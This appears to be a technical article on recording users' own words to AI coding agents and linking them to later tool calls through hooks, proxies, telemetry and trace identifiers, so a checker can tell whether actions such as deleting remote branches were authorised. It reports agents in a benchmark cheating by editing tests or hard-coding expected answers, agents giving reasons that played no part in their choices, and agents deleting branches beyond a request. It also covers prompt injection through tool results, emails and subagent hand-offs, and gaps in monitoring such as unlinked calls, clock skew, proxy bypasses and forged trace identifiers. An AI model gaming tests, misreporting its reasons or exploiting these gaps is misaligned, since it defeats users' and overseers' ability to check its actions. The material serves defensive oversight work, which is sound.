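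The test used 206 programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass them only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. In 44 of the 49, the agent disclosed the cheat in at least one of its stated reasons. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". In the other five, the reason was too vague or only described a problem with the test. The comparison of files found contradictions in only three runs, and the agents had also disclosed the cheating in all three.

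A disclosure rate of 90 per cent is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often a checker would catch cheating. Bobadilla and colleagues rated the reasons only in runs they already knew contained a cheat, so the figure doesn't show how often a checker would wrongly flag an honest run. Nobody was attacking the agents or telling them what to write. The agents may also have been open about hard-coding answers because they thought it was an acceptable way to pass the tests. Most importantly, the experiment measured whether agents describe their actions truthfully. An agent that deletes remote branches by mistake can describe the deletion truthfully and still be wrong about what the user asked for.

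Other studies suggest that agents' statements about what they will do are more reliable than their statements about why. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated conclusions with their next actions. Two models appeared to contradict themselves in 26.4 and 22.0 per cent of decisions when one method was used to extract their conclusions. Most of these apparent contradictions were errors in the method, which often picked out an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. The real gap between conclusions and actions was small.

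The evidence is less favourable for the reasons an agent gives. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that used a hint to reach an answer mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that played no part in the decision. A `context` field is prone to this problem, because a model usually writes the tool's name before the arguments and so has already chosen the tool when it explains the choice.

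Asking for an explanation may also change what the agent does. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that having models state whether they needed a tool before they solved a problem changed their tool use on up to nearly half of the samples. That question differs from the one in a `context` field, but anyone who adds such a field should compare the agent's behaviour with and without it.

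A proxy can still use the explanation as a reason to block a call. For example, if the agent writes that it is deleting a branch the user wanted to keep, the proxy has a good reason to stop the call. But the proxy should not allow a call it would otherwise block just because the agent writes that the user approved the deletion.

### A user goal in the message's metadata

If the host's developers cooperate, the host can copy the user's words into a call's `_meta` data without passing them through the model. PostHog's Rust library already reads a value called `userIntent` there, under the key `io.modelcontextprotocol/aiInvocation`, and records that the client supplied it.

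The Model Context Protocol's naming rules reserve that key's prefix for the protocol itself. But the core specification does not list the key, and none of the protocol's accepted or final proposals mentions a user's goal or intent in its title. Until there is a common definition, a proxy that receives a `userIntent` can't determine whether it contains the user's words or a model's summary of them. A vendor could solve this for its own products by using separate keys for the user's words and the agent's reason.

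### Asking for the whole conversation

A field for the prompt and the conversation history, like HyprMCP's, captures the user's request more closely than a short explanation does. But the text is still the model's copy. The model may shorten it or leave something out, and a hijacked model can change it. The model also has to write the history again for each call, which takes time and money.

Privacy is the larger problem. A field for the conversation history bypasses MCP's principle that the conversation stays with the host, because the host treats the text as an ordinary argument and sends it. If another company runs the server or gateway, that company receives everything the model copied, including remarks unrelated to the tool. Attackers can use the same technique. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) studies malicious logging tools that collect the user's query and the agent's reply. OpenAI requires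 developers who submit plugins to publish what personal data they collect, why, who receives it and how long they keep it. Its guidelines also call for collecting as little as possible, which would be hard to reconcile with a field that collects the conversation by default.

### Putting the question to the user

Elicitation lets a server ask the user for information during a tool call. A proxy can use it too, because the client treats the proxy as the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a form mode, in which the host shows a short form, and a URL mode, which sends the user to a web page.

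Suppose that the proxy receives the call to delete `feature/login-page`. It holds the call back and returns this result instead:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "The agent wants to delete feature/login-page from the shared server. What should happen to it?",
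        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "decision": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["Delete it", "Keep it"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["decision"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "..."
}
```

The host displays the form and shows which server sent it. The client then sends the whole call again with a new `id`, the user's answer, and the unchanged `requestState`, a piece of text in which the proxy can store any information it needs later. The proxy forwards or refuses the call based on the answer. Before the July 2026 revision, the server sent its question separately and waited for the reply on an open connection.

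The answer comes from the user, not the model, so it is much better evidence than a `context` field. It can even be better evidence than the original request, because the user confirms on the form whether to clean up this particular branch, which "clean up old branches" left unclear.

A proxy has to handle the details with some care:

- The client reports one of three actions: accept, decline, or cancel. "Accept" only means that the user submitted the form, so a user who chose "Keep it" has also accepted. "Cancel" means that the user closed the form without choosing, which is not permission either.
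- Forms can have default values, and clients should fill them in beforehand. If "Delete it" were the default, a user who pressed the button without reading would appear to have approved the deletion.
- The proxy should write the question from the call's arguments. If it repeated the agent's explanation, an attacker's text could persuade the user to agree.
- The repeated call should have the same arguments as the one the user saw. The proxy can store a signed copy of them in `requestState` and compare.

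In form mode, the proxy must also trust that the host showed the question to a person. URL mode depends less on the host because the user answers on a page that the client can't read. The maintainers designed this mode for passwords, payments and similar matters, but a proxy could also use it to have the user sign in and confirm a deletion. The user would have to leave the application for a browser.

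### Which applications support it

Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* lists what applications supported in August 2026, according to their documentation, release notes or source code. Vercel sells hosting for MCP servers, and it warns that the list will soon be out of date. These are some of the entries:

| Application | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes |
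| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Yes | Documented, but a user has reported failures |
| Cursor | Yes | Not documented |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | Not documented |
| Goose | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | No | No |
| Claude.ai | No | No |

Even a client that supports questions may not return an answer. Codex's approval policies can reject a question before the user sees it, Goose times out after five minutes, and Cursor has an unresolved report of agents hanging on Windows. Clients declare with each call which modes they support, so the proxy can at least detect when it can't ask. It must then apply a fixed rule to allow or block the call.

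### The cost in interruptions

In the invented example of the clean-up requests, 40 of the 220 remote deletions were unauthorised. A proxy that asked the user before each remote deletion could stop all 40 if every user answered carefully, but it would also question 180 users who had already requested the deletion. It would ask 5.5 questions for each unauthorised deletion it stopped.

A proxy that asks the user before every change would ask often. In the 400 runs by Bobadilla and colleagues, 2,126 of the 6,998 tool calls changed something. Each run was an attempt to write a single function, so the proxy would have interrupted the user about five times per run. People who get this many questions tend to start approving them without reading them.

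The proxy can reduce the number of forms by asking the user only about destructive calls, or by asking once about a whole group of calls. Grouping is difficult because the connection doesn't show which calls belong to the same task. If the agent deletes twelve branches one at a time, the user may get twelve forms. If the agent works overnight, nobody is there to fill in the forms.

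## Recording the request where the user enters it

The user has already typed the request into the host before the first tool call, so an organisation can save it there instead of asking for it again. It can capture the user's own words through a hook that the host runs when someone submits a prompt, a proxy between the host and the model, or telemetry from the agent's software. The evidence on all three comes mainly from vendors' documentation of their own products, which describes how the features should work but not how reliably they do.

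### A hook that runs when the user submits a prompt

A hook is a script or other handler that the host runs automatically at a fixed point in its work. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty such points in Claude Code. The one that matters here is `UserPromptSubmit`, which fires before the model processes a prompt. To install a recorder, someone adds an entry to a settings file with a command to run or a web address to send the data to. In the branch case, the recorder would receive something like this:

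```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "transcript_path": "/home/dana/.claude/projects/.../transcript.jsonl",
  "cwd": "/home/dana/shop",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "UserPromptSubmit",
  "prompt": "clean up old branches"
}
```

Anthropic also lists `prompt_id`, which identifies the prompt in progress, as a field common to all hooks, but the example for this event omits it. The input doesn't include the user's name or the time, so the script has to add both.

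The `prompt` field contains what the user submitted, including pasted text that the screen shows only as a placeholder. In some sessions, pasted text has a marker line before and after it, so a recorder can separate it from what the user typed. If the user types a custom command such as `/deploy staging`, the hook receives that line but not the instructions the command stands for.

Files are a bigger gap in the record. When a user mentions a file with an `@`, Claude Code inserts the contents while it builds the prompt. This isn't a tool call, so tool-call hooks don't fire, and the prompt hook receives only the submitted text. If an administrator turns this insertion off, the agent has to read the file with a tool, and a tool-call hook can record that.

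`UserPromptSubmit` also fires without a typed prompt when a scheduled task starts, a background subagent (a helper that the main agent started) reports back, or another session sends a message. Its documented input has no field that distinguishes these cases from a typed prompt. A recorder that attributes every prompt to the user would therefore store a subagent's report as a user request, including any instruction the subagent had copied from a web page.

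The hook may also record a prompt twice. If the user presses Esc while hooks are still checking a prompt, Claude Code puts the text back in the input box and runs the hooks again when the user resends it.

If the recorder crashes or takes longer than 30 seconds, the agent carries on with the prompt by default, and the request may go unrecorded. An organisation that would rather stop work than lose a record can set the hook's `onFailure` option to `block`.

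Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an event of the same name. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex supplies an identifier for the turn as well as one for the session. Hooks are on by default, but Codex runs one from a user's or project's settings only after the user has reviewed and trusted its exact definition. If someone changes the definition, Codex skips the hook, and prompts go unrecorded, until the user trusts it again. Codex also starts all matching hooks at once, so a recorder may save a prompt that another hook blocks.

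Some hosts let a hook rewrite the user's prompt. GitHub's *User prompt submitted* explains that a hook in the Copilot SDK can return a modified prompt, which the agent uses instead of the original. A recorder for that SDK should save the original, since the modified version is partly the work of whoever wrote the hook. Claude Code's prompt hook can add text or block the prompt but can't rewrite it.

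Developers can turn off the recorder by deleting its hooks from their own settings, but in both Claude Code and Codex an administrator can install hooks that users can't disable. Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the settings file in a user's home directory, so a recorder installed only there won't run in those sessions.

### A proxy between the host and the model

The host sends the user's words over a network, usually to the model provider's servers. A proxy on that connection can record them, unlike the tool proxy, which sits between the host and the tools. To install one, an administrator changes the address where the host sends model requests. Claude Code reads this address from the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` environment variable, and Codex reads it from the `openai_base_url` setting.

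A request to the model usually contains the whole conversation so far, because the model needs it to choose the next step. When the agent in the branch case has listed the remote branches and is about to choose its next call, the request contains these parts in Anthropic's message format:

| Part of the request | How the format labels it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions to the model | `system` | Mostly the host's developers |
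| "clean up old branches" | Text in a message with the role `user` | The user |
| The call that lists the branches | `tool_use` in a message with the role `assistant` | The model |
| The list of branches | `tool_result` in a message with the role `user` | The tool |

The role alone doesn't identify the user's words, because tool results have the role `user` too. If the proxy saved everything with that role, it would store web pages and emails as part of the user's request. If an email contained a hidden instruction to forward an invoice, that instruction would then look like the user's permission to forward it. The proxy therefore has to inspect the blocks in each message and leave out the tool results. OpenAI's chat format makes this easier by giving tool results a separate role.

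*Local proxy & autoconfig*, from the security software company Wazuh, describes a proxy that runs on the user's machine. The proxy applies its full rules to the newest user turn and separate rules for third-party material to tool results. It logs earlier turns but never blocks because of them, since otherwise one old paragraph about prompt injection would block every later request in the session.

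Wazuh built the proxy to find secrets and attacks, and a proxy that records user requests has to do more. The words "clean up old branches" reach it again with every model call, so it has to save them once and recognise the repeats. It also has to handle text that the host adds to what the model reads, such as the contents of files mentioned with an `@` and the output of some hooks. The proxy therefore receives more than the prompt hook does, but it can be difficult to identify where each piece came from.

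Agents also write prompts. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages takes a `prompt` argument, which the agent writes and a model applies to the page. The main agent also writes the instructions for a subagent. In the traffic, this text may have the same label as a user's message. Claude Code's telemetry marks each model request as coming from the main conversation, a subagent or an auxiliary function, and a proxy would need a similar label from the host.

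When a conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, the host may replace earlier messages with a model-written summary. Later requests then contain only the summary of those messages, so the proxy has the originals only if it saved them when they first appeared.

The proxy records nothing when a client takes another route, and Wazuh lists many of these routes for its own product:

- Applications that ignore the configured address, such as Claude Desktop's Code tab. Wazuh covers prompts there with a hook instead.
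- Claude Desktop's chat, the ChatGPT desktop app, and chat services in a browser.
- Calls to other parts of a provider's service, such as file uploads and batches, which the proxy forwards without inspection even though some contain prompts.
- Request bodies over 8 MB. The proxy forwards these uninspected but notes that it skipped them.
- Programs that already use another gateway, which the installer leaves alone unless an administrator overrides it.
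- A second person on the same machine, until someone runs the configuration for that person too.

Wazuh also chose to let people keep working if its proxy stops. The configuration it adds to the shell checks whether the proxy is running and, if it isn't, leaves the usual address in place. However, this leaves a gap in the record while the proxy is stopped.

A user who can change the address that requests are sent to, or use another API key, can bypass the proxy. An organisation can prevent some of these bypasses by controlling its machines and blocking direct connections to model providers, or by issuing API keys only to the proxy. Codex ignores `openai_base_url` in a project's configuration, so a downloaded repository can't redirect the traffic.

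Text labelled "prompt" in a product's logs may not be the user's request. Wazuh's *Agentic / MCP proxy* describes a separate tool proxy that inspects tool calls "as prompts", but the agent writes the arguments of those calls.

### Telemetry from the agent

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can export telemetry, which is data about a program's own activity, through OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for logs, measurements and traces. An administrator supplies the address of a collector, and the agent sends the collector an event when the user submits a prompt and others for model requests and tool calls. The recording code is already in the product, so the administrator doesn't need a script or a proxy.

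OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to the data about a model call. Gemini CLI follows them in fields such as `gen_ai.input.messages` for the messages sent to the model, `gen_ai.output.messages` for its replies, and `gen_ai.system_instructions` for system text. Although system text has its own field, the input messages can include earlier turns and tool results, so a recorder still has to select the user's words.

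Common field names don't guarantee that a product exports the text. The three coding agents have their own settings for prompts, with different defaults:

| Product | Telemetry export by default | Prompt text once export is on | Setting that controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Left out | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` |
| Codex | Off | Left out | `log_user_prompt` |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Included | `logPrompts` |

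The settings come from Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* as of June 2026, and Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* as of May 2026. If an administrator turned on telemetry and changed nothing else, Gemini CLI would record the words "clean up old branches", while Claude Code and Codex would record only that someone had submitted a 21-character prompt.

Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and users with paid API keys keep access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Anyone who has moved to Antigravity CLI should check its settings separately.

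Turning on the recording of prompt text in Claude Code also turns on the recording of the model's replies unless the administrator sets a separate variable for them, so an organisation that wants only the user's requests has to switch the replies off explicitly. The prompt text can also be lost after it leaves the host, because Claude Code exports fields named `prompt` and `prompt.id`, and some databases read the dot as meaning that `id` belongs inside an object called `prompt`. Anthropic added a copy of the text under the name `prompt_text` to avoid this.

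Telemetry has some of the same gaps as the prompt hook. Claude Code's `user_prompt` event also covers turns that the program starts itself, and the documented fields don't identify those turns. An administrator can get a fuller record by having Claude Code export the complete body of each model request, but those bodies contain the same mixture of texts that a model-traffic proxy has to sort through.

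Codex sends its telemetry events in batches, so the request may reach the collector after the agent has acted on it. Telemetry is therefore fine for an audit trail, but a checker that has to stop a deletion before it happens can't rely on it. A prompt hook is more suitable for such a checker because the host normally waits for the hook before starting the model.

Administrators can fix most of these settings centrally. Claude Code ignores repository settings that turn on telemetry, choose its destination or capture content, and Codex ignores all telemetry settings in project files. However, a repository's settings can turn off Claude Code's event export unless the administrator or the user's environment has set that option. Other products may need their own configuration, even if they come from the same company. Anthropic says that administrators configure telemetry separately for Cowork,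 another of its products that exports user prompts, but that applications built with its Agent SDK run Claude Code as a separate process, which exports the telemetry.

### Why the first message is not enough

Each capture point produces a series of messages, and it may seem sufficient to keep the first one, since it starts the task. But users often narrow or widen a task while the agent works. The table shows how a second message could change the branch request:

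| What the user adds after "clean up old branches" | May the agent now delete remote branches? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unclear |
| "Only the ones on my laptop" | No |
| "Yes, do the ones on the server too" | Yes, if they are old |
| "Stop, I'll do it myself" | No, and no local ones either |

A checker that has only the first message has to treat all four cases alike.

The recorder should save every user message as a separate record and never overwrite an earlier one, because the latest message may not make sense on its own. For example, "Yes, do the ones on the server too" leaves out that the user is talking about branches and that the branches must be old.

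The time of each message matters as well. Suppose the agent deletes a remote branch at 9:16 and the user writes "only the ones on my laptop" at 9:17. The deletion may still have gone beyond the original request, but the agent didn't disobey the later limit. Without the times, an auditor might conclude that it had.

### What else belongs in the record

When the user answers a request for approval, the recorder should save the agent's question with the answer. If the user types "yes, go ahead", the prompt hook records those words, but they don't show what the user agreed to. The recorder should also mark the question as the agent's text so that a checker doesn't mistake it for the user's own wording.

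Users also approve actions by clicking in a permission dialog, which a prompt hook doesn't record. Claude Code's telemetry records these decisions and distinguishes those made by the user from those made by a configuration setting or a hook. Codex similarly separates user decisions from configuration. This matters because a rule that always allows `git push`, for example, isn't evidence that the user wanted a push in this task.

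Claude Code has a separate hook for answers to MCP elicitation forms, `ElicitationResult`, which fires after the user responds and before the answer goes to the server. The agent can also question the user through the `AskUserQuestion` tool, whose answer comes back as a tool result. A model-traffic proxy that drops tool results needs an exception for this tool to keep the user's answer.

The record should include any attachments the user refers to, as in "delete the branches in this list". The recorder should save the file's path and the version the user attached, because the file may change before anyone checks the deletion. It should also keep attached or pasted text separate from the user's instructions. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a pasted email hasn't authorised the actions requested in it.

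Standing instruction files contain text that the host gives the model in every session. Claude Code reads files named `CLAUDE.md`, which might include a line such as "never delete remote branches without asking". The `InstructionsLoaded` hook reports the file's path, its scope and why Claude Code loaded it, and a recorder can use the path to save a copy. The hook doesn't fire for `AGENTS.md`, a similar file, when Claude Code reads it directly.

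The scope matters because the user may not have written the file. A file in the user's settings probably reflects their wishes, but one in a shared project could come from any contributor, including an attacker. As a precaution, a checker could let project files restrict what the agent may do but not grant new permissions. It would need the source of each text to do this.

For a scheduled run, the recorder should save the text that started the run and a pointer to the message in which someone set up the schedule. If a user asked last month for a weekly clean-up of local branches, that request is the evidence of what they wanted from tonight's run. Without the pointer, the record wouldn't show where tonight's prompt came from. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, a hook can supply the session's first user message, so that message may come from a script. The record shouldn't then present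 the message as something a person typed, and the person responsible for it is whoever set up the script.

### A minimal record for the branch deletion

In *What a Real MCP Audit Trail for Tool Calls Looks Like*, an article published by the gateway vendor Archestra, Chi recommends a much larger record, with the caller's identity, the tool's full input and output, the last few turns of the conversation and a key for running the call again. Chi recommends recording this at the gateway, but the host would then have to send the conversation there. Keeping only the last few turns could also lose the original request in a long session. In Chi's example, the prompt that led to the call appears as "User asked to notify #deploys after CI passed", which reads like a summary rather than the user's own words.

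The request can have a small record of its own, separate from the tool calls. For the branch case, a script behind the prompt hook could write this:

```json
{
  "user": "dana@example.com",
  "session": "abc123",
  "turn": "550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z",
  "text": "clean up old branches",
  "source": "presumed_typed",
  "capture_point": "prompt_hook"
}
```

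The recorder fills in the fields as follows:

- `user` is the person whose request it is. The hook's input doesn't include this, so the script has to take it from the account signed in on the machine. Shared accounts need extra care. When Claude works in a channel through Claude Tag, for example, it uses the organisation's shared identity, and the user fields in the telemetry don't identify who asked.
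- `session` groups the messages of one conversation. It comes from the hook's `session_id`.
- `turn` identifies this message within the session. Claude Code calls it `prompt_id` and Codex calls it `turn_id`. Later tool calls need the same value, or some other link, so that a checker can find the request behind them.
- `time` is when the user submitted the message. The script reads it from the machine's clock.
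- `text` is the exact wording, without corrections or a summary. A recorder can replace it with a pointer to a copy elsewhere, which keeps long attachments and sensitive text out of the main log.
- `source` describes where the text came from, such as typing, a paste, an approval, an instruction file, a schedule, a subagent or a script. Here it is "presumed" because Claude Code's hook doesn't distinguish typed prompts from automatic ones. The script can rule out some alternatives, for instance by comparing the text with the last report from each subagent.
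- `capture_point` is where the recorder obtained the text. An auditor can use it to work out which gaps to expect, such as missing file contents after a prompt hook.

If the recorder uses a pointer, it shouldn't rely on the host's transcript. Claude Code writes its transcript with a delay, so the newest message may be missing when a hook runs. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their transcript formats can change. The file may also be on the user's machine, where the user can edit or delete it.

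If Dana then writes "only the ones on my laptop", the recorder adds a second record with the same session and a new turn:

```json
{
  "user": "dana@example.com",
  "session": "abc123",
  "turn": "7d9f2c1e-3b60-4a8e-9f15-c2d84e6b7a03",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:15:40Z",
  "text": "only the ones on my laptop",
  "source": "presumed_typed",
  "capture_point": "prompt_hook"
}
```

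## Linking the recorded request to later tool calls

The recorder now has Dana's words, and the tool proxy has a log of what her agent did. Before a checker can compare them, it has to find the request that led to each call. Usually, the host creates an identifier when the user submits a message and attaches it to every tool call that follows. The identifier can be a random string, so the proxy can group the calls without receiving the user's words.

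### Identifiers that already exist

A host and its MCP client normally create several identifiers, but not all of them can link a tool call to the user's request.

| Identifier | What it groups | Can it link a call to a request? |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | All messages and calls in one conversation | Only roughly, because a conversation may contain many requests |
| Turn identifier | One user message and the work that follows it | Yes, if the tool log has it too |
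| Tool-call identifier | One tool call | Yes, through a host log that lists it beside the turn |
| `id` in an MCP message | A call and its reply | No, because the client may use the same value again later |
| Trace identifier | One piece of work across several programs | Yes, if the host starts a trace for each user message |

Claude Code's telemetry includes the first three as `session.id`, `prompt.id` and `tool_use_id`. Hooks receive the same `tool_use_id`, so a script's record of a tool call can be matched with the telemetry for that call and then with the user's prompt. But this matching happens inside the host, and MCP has no reserved field for passing any of these IDs to a tool proxy.

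MCP dropped its session identifier in July 2026. It was never a good substitute for a turn identifier, because it identified a connection, and one connection could serve several conversations. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, should instead return an identifier such as `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls.

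A proxy could try to track user requests in the same way, but the model would then write the identifier. An agent that has confused two tasks could write the wrong one, and a hijacked agent could choose the identifier of a request that permits more actions. It's safer for the host's code to attach the identifier after the model has chosen the call.

### A trace identifier in `_meta`

Distributed tracing is a way to follow one piece of work through several programs. Each step, such as a model request or a tool call, is a span with its own identifier, and all the spans in one piece of work share a trace identifier. MCP reserves the key `traceparent` in `_meta` for passing these identifiers along. In the branch deletion, it might look like this, with the other `_meta` keys omitted:

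```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
  }
}
```

The hyphens separate four parts: the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the span that sent the message, and a flag for whether the sender recorded the trace.

Several development kits used this key before the maintainers added it to the specification. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the maintainers standardized the name because a kit that chose a different one, such as one with an MCP prefix, would break the link between logs. With a common name, a trace can start in the host and continue through the client, the server and any service that the server calls.

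The key is still optional. *MCP Tracing*, from the tracing software company Langfuse, notes that clients and servers produce separate traces by default. To join them, the client has to put its current trace context into `_meta`, and the server has to read and restore it before starting work. A proxy only needs to log the value and forward it.

Support varies between development kits. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the Strands client adds the trace context to outgoing tool calls, but reading it on the server requires patching private parts of version 1 of MCP's Python package. Version 2 passes the context on automatically. MCP's Ruby kit leaves the trace keys untouched, and the developer has to connect them to a tracing system.

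A host can also send its own identifiers. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* has a `session_id` and a `request_id` in `_meta`. These are convenient when one organisation runs both the host and the proxy, but another company's proxy wouldn't be able to interpret them.

### One deletion in both logs

To link the logs, the minimal record of Dana's request needs one more field, for the trace identifier. The deletion then passes through these steps:

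1. Dana submits "clean up old branches". The host starts a trace, and the recorder saves its identifier with her message.
2. The model chooses a deletion. The host gives the call its own span and sends the MCP message with a `traceparent`.
3. The proxy copies the trace identifier into its log, along with the time, the tool and the arguments.
4. The checker looks up that trace identifier in the request log. It does this before the proxy forwards the call if it is supposed to stop bad calls, or afterwards if it only audits them.

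Suppose that Dana also sends her second message, "only the ones on my laptop", and that the agent overlooks it. The request log would contain:

| Time | Session | Trace | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | `abc123` | `0af7…` | clean up old branches |
| 09:15:40 | `abc123` | `83c1…` | only the ones on my laptop |

The tool log would contain:

| Time | Trace | Tool | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:38 | `0af7…` | `delete_remote_branch` | `feature/login-page` |
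| 09:16:05 | `83c1…` | `delete_remote_branch` | `feature/search` |

The trace identifier links the second deletion to the second message, which doesn't mention branches. The checker therefore uses the trace to find the session, and then collects everything Dana had written in that session before the call. In SQL, the common language for database queries, this could be:

```sql
SELECT t.time, t.tool, t.branch, r.time, r.text
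FROM tool_log AS t
LEFT JOIN request_log AS link ON link.trace = t.trace
LEFT JOIN request_log AS r
  ON r.session = link.session AND r.time <= t.time
ORDER BY t.time, r.time;
```

The query returns one message for the first deletion and both messages for the second, so the checker can detect that the second deletion broke a limit. `LEFT JOIN` keeps tool calls with no matching request. An ordinary join would leave them out, and an auditor might then conclude that every call had a request behind it.

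Claude Code can supply much of this without a separate recorder. When tracing is on, Claude Code starts a top-level span for each user prompt and places the model requests and tool calls under it. An administrator can include the prompt's text in the span, so that the tracing database also serves as the request log.

### How the link breaks

The most obvious failure is that the host doesn't send an identifier. In Claude Code, for example, tracing is a beta feature that is off by default. When tracing is on, Claude Code sends `traceparent` as an HTTP header on calls to MCP servers, so a proxy should check the headers as well as `_meta`. A local server that communicates through standard input and output receives no HTTP headers.

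By default, Claude Code sends the header only if `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` is unset or points to Anthropic's own service, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. If an organisation changes this address to route model traffic through a proxy that records prompts, Claude Code stops sending the identifier that would link those prompts to tool calls, unless the organisation sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT` to 1.

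The identifier may also arrive without the request record. Anthropic warns in its guide to Agent SDK telemetry that if the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the telemetry is dropped without an error in the application. By default, the software sends traces and logs every five seconds, so a killed process can lose whatever it hasn't yet sent.

Without an identifier, the checker has to match calls to requests by time and content, for example by assigning each call to the user's most recent message. This fails when several requests are open at once. Suppose Dana types "clean up old branches" in one window and, seven seconds later, "delete the login-page branch everywhere" in another. The proxy then receives a call to delete `feature/login-page` on the server. The checker approves the call because the most recent message authorises the deletion, even if the call came from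 the agent in the first window.

The query above can make a similar error if the host's and the proxy's clocks disagree. If the proxy's clock is 30 seconds slow, it logs the 09:16:05 deletion at 09:15:35, five seconds before Dana's second message. The query then leaves out the limit in that message, and the deletion looks no worse than the first one. Numbering the messages within each session is more reliable, because the checker can include every message up to the one the trace points to. Claude Code's event counter isn't suitable for this, because it restarts from zero when a new process resumes an old session.

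An identifier can be present and still point to too much or too little:

- In Claude Code, `prompt.id` covers everything from one prompt until the next. A call with the second prompt's identifier may continue work that the first prompt started, which is another reason to retrieve the whole session.
- An application built with the Agent SDK can place several prompts inside one larger trace. They then share a trace identifier, and the checker has to follow the chain of spans up from the tool call to the right prompt.
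- Turns that start without the user also produce prompt events, so the link may lead to text that no person wrote.

A checker needs a verdict for tool calls it can't link to a recorded request. Ardur's *Execution Receipt v0.1*, a specification for recording whether agents' tool calls comply with a policy, has three verdicts: compliant, violation and insufficient evidence. Insufficient evidence applies when required evidence is missing, hidden, revoked or inconsistent, and the specification forbids treating it as permission. A proxy could reasonably let unlinked reads through and hold unlinked deletions until someone confirms them.

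Even a complete link is only as trustworthy as the program that supplied it, because a trace identifier doesn't prove which program made the call. Claude Code, for example, passes the current `traceparent` to every shell command the agent runs, so a script that the agent starts could put a valid identifier on its own calls.

### When one agent instructs another

Many agents hand parts of a task to subagents. Suppose Dana asks the main agent to "clean up old branches", and it starts a subagent with the instruction "Delete every branch on the server that nobody has touched since March." This instruction appears where a user's message would normally be in the subagent's conversation. A checker that looks only at that conversation will treat remote deletion as something the user explicitly requested, although Dana never mentioned the server.

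Anthropic handles this in Claude Code by running its classifier at both ends of the hand-off to a subagent. When the main agent delegates work, the classifier still has access to the user's messages, so it can identify the instruction as the agent's own choice and block the delegation. If the delegation goes ahead, the subagent's actions go through the same checks as the main agent's.

The second check takes place when the subagent finishes, and the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. This is because an injected instruction in something the subagent read may have turned it from a harmless task to a harmful one. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code passes the results to the main agent with a security warning in front. The warning may stop the main agent from acting on a compromised result, but it can't undo what the subagent has already done, such as deleting a branch.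 Anthropic gives no separate figures for how well either check works.

Claude Code's traces nest a subagent's spans under the tool call that started it, so the whole delegation appears as one trace. The checker can therefore follow a deletion by the subagent back to Dana's message and compare the two without relying on the main agent's instruction. The recorder should still save that instruction, labelled as text written by an agent, because it shows where the limits were dropped.

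The trace may end where another organisation's agent takes over, since that organisation may start its own trace or not use tracing. The first organisation can then show what it delegated but needs the other's records to show what happened next.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Identity standards address the related question of whom a program is acting for. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user allow an application to act on an account without giving it the password. The application receives an access token and presents it with each request.

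With OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a program can swap one token for another that names both the user and the program acting for them. A token for Dana's agent might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "aud": "https://git.example.com",
  "scope": "branches:delete"
}
```

`sub` is the user, `act` is the agent acting for her, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. If the coding agent hands the work to a subagent, another exchange can produce a token with the subagent in `act` and the coding agent nested inside that claim. The Git server can then log that a subagent deleted the branch on Dana's behalf, which is much better than logging only a shared service account.

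However, `branches:delete` is a standing permission, like those in MCP's access tokens, and it would be the same whatever Dana had asked for today.

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) finds the same limit in several current IETF efforts. WIMSE, a project on identity for software services, lets one service verify which other service sent a request. The Agent Identity Protocol covers how an agent identifies itself to the services it calls, and another draft applies OAuth-style flows to agents. According to Nelson, all of them rely on the company operating the agent to represent the user's wishes correctly. Nelson is proposing an alternative, so this isn't a neutral survey, but the point about purpose holds for the token above.

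When one application serves many people through Anthropic's Agent SDK, the telemetry identifies the application's credential by default, so developers have to add the identity of the person behind each request.

### Signatures and hash chains

So far, the checker has had to trust whoever keeps the logs. An administrator could hide the agent's mistake by deleting the words "only the ones on my laptop" from the request log, and nothing in the tables above would reveal the change. Signatures and hash chains make such changes detectable.

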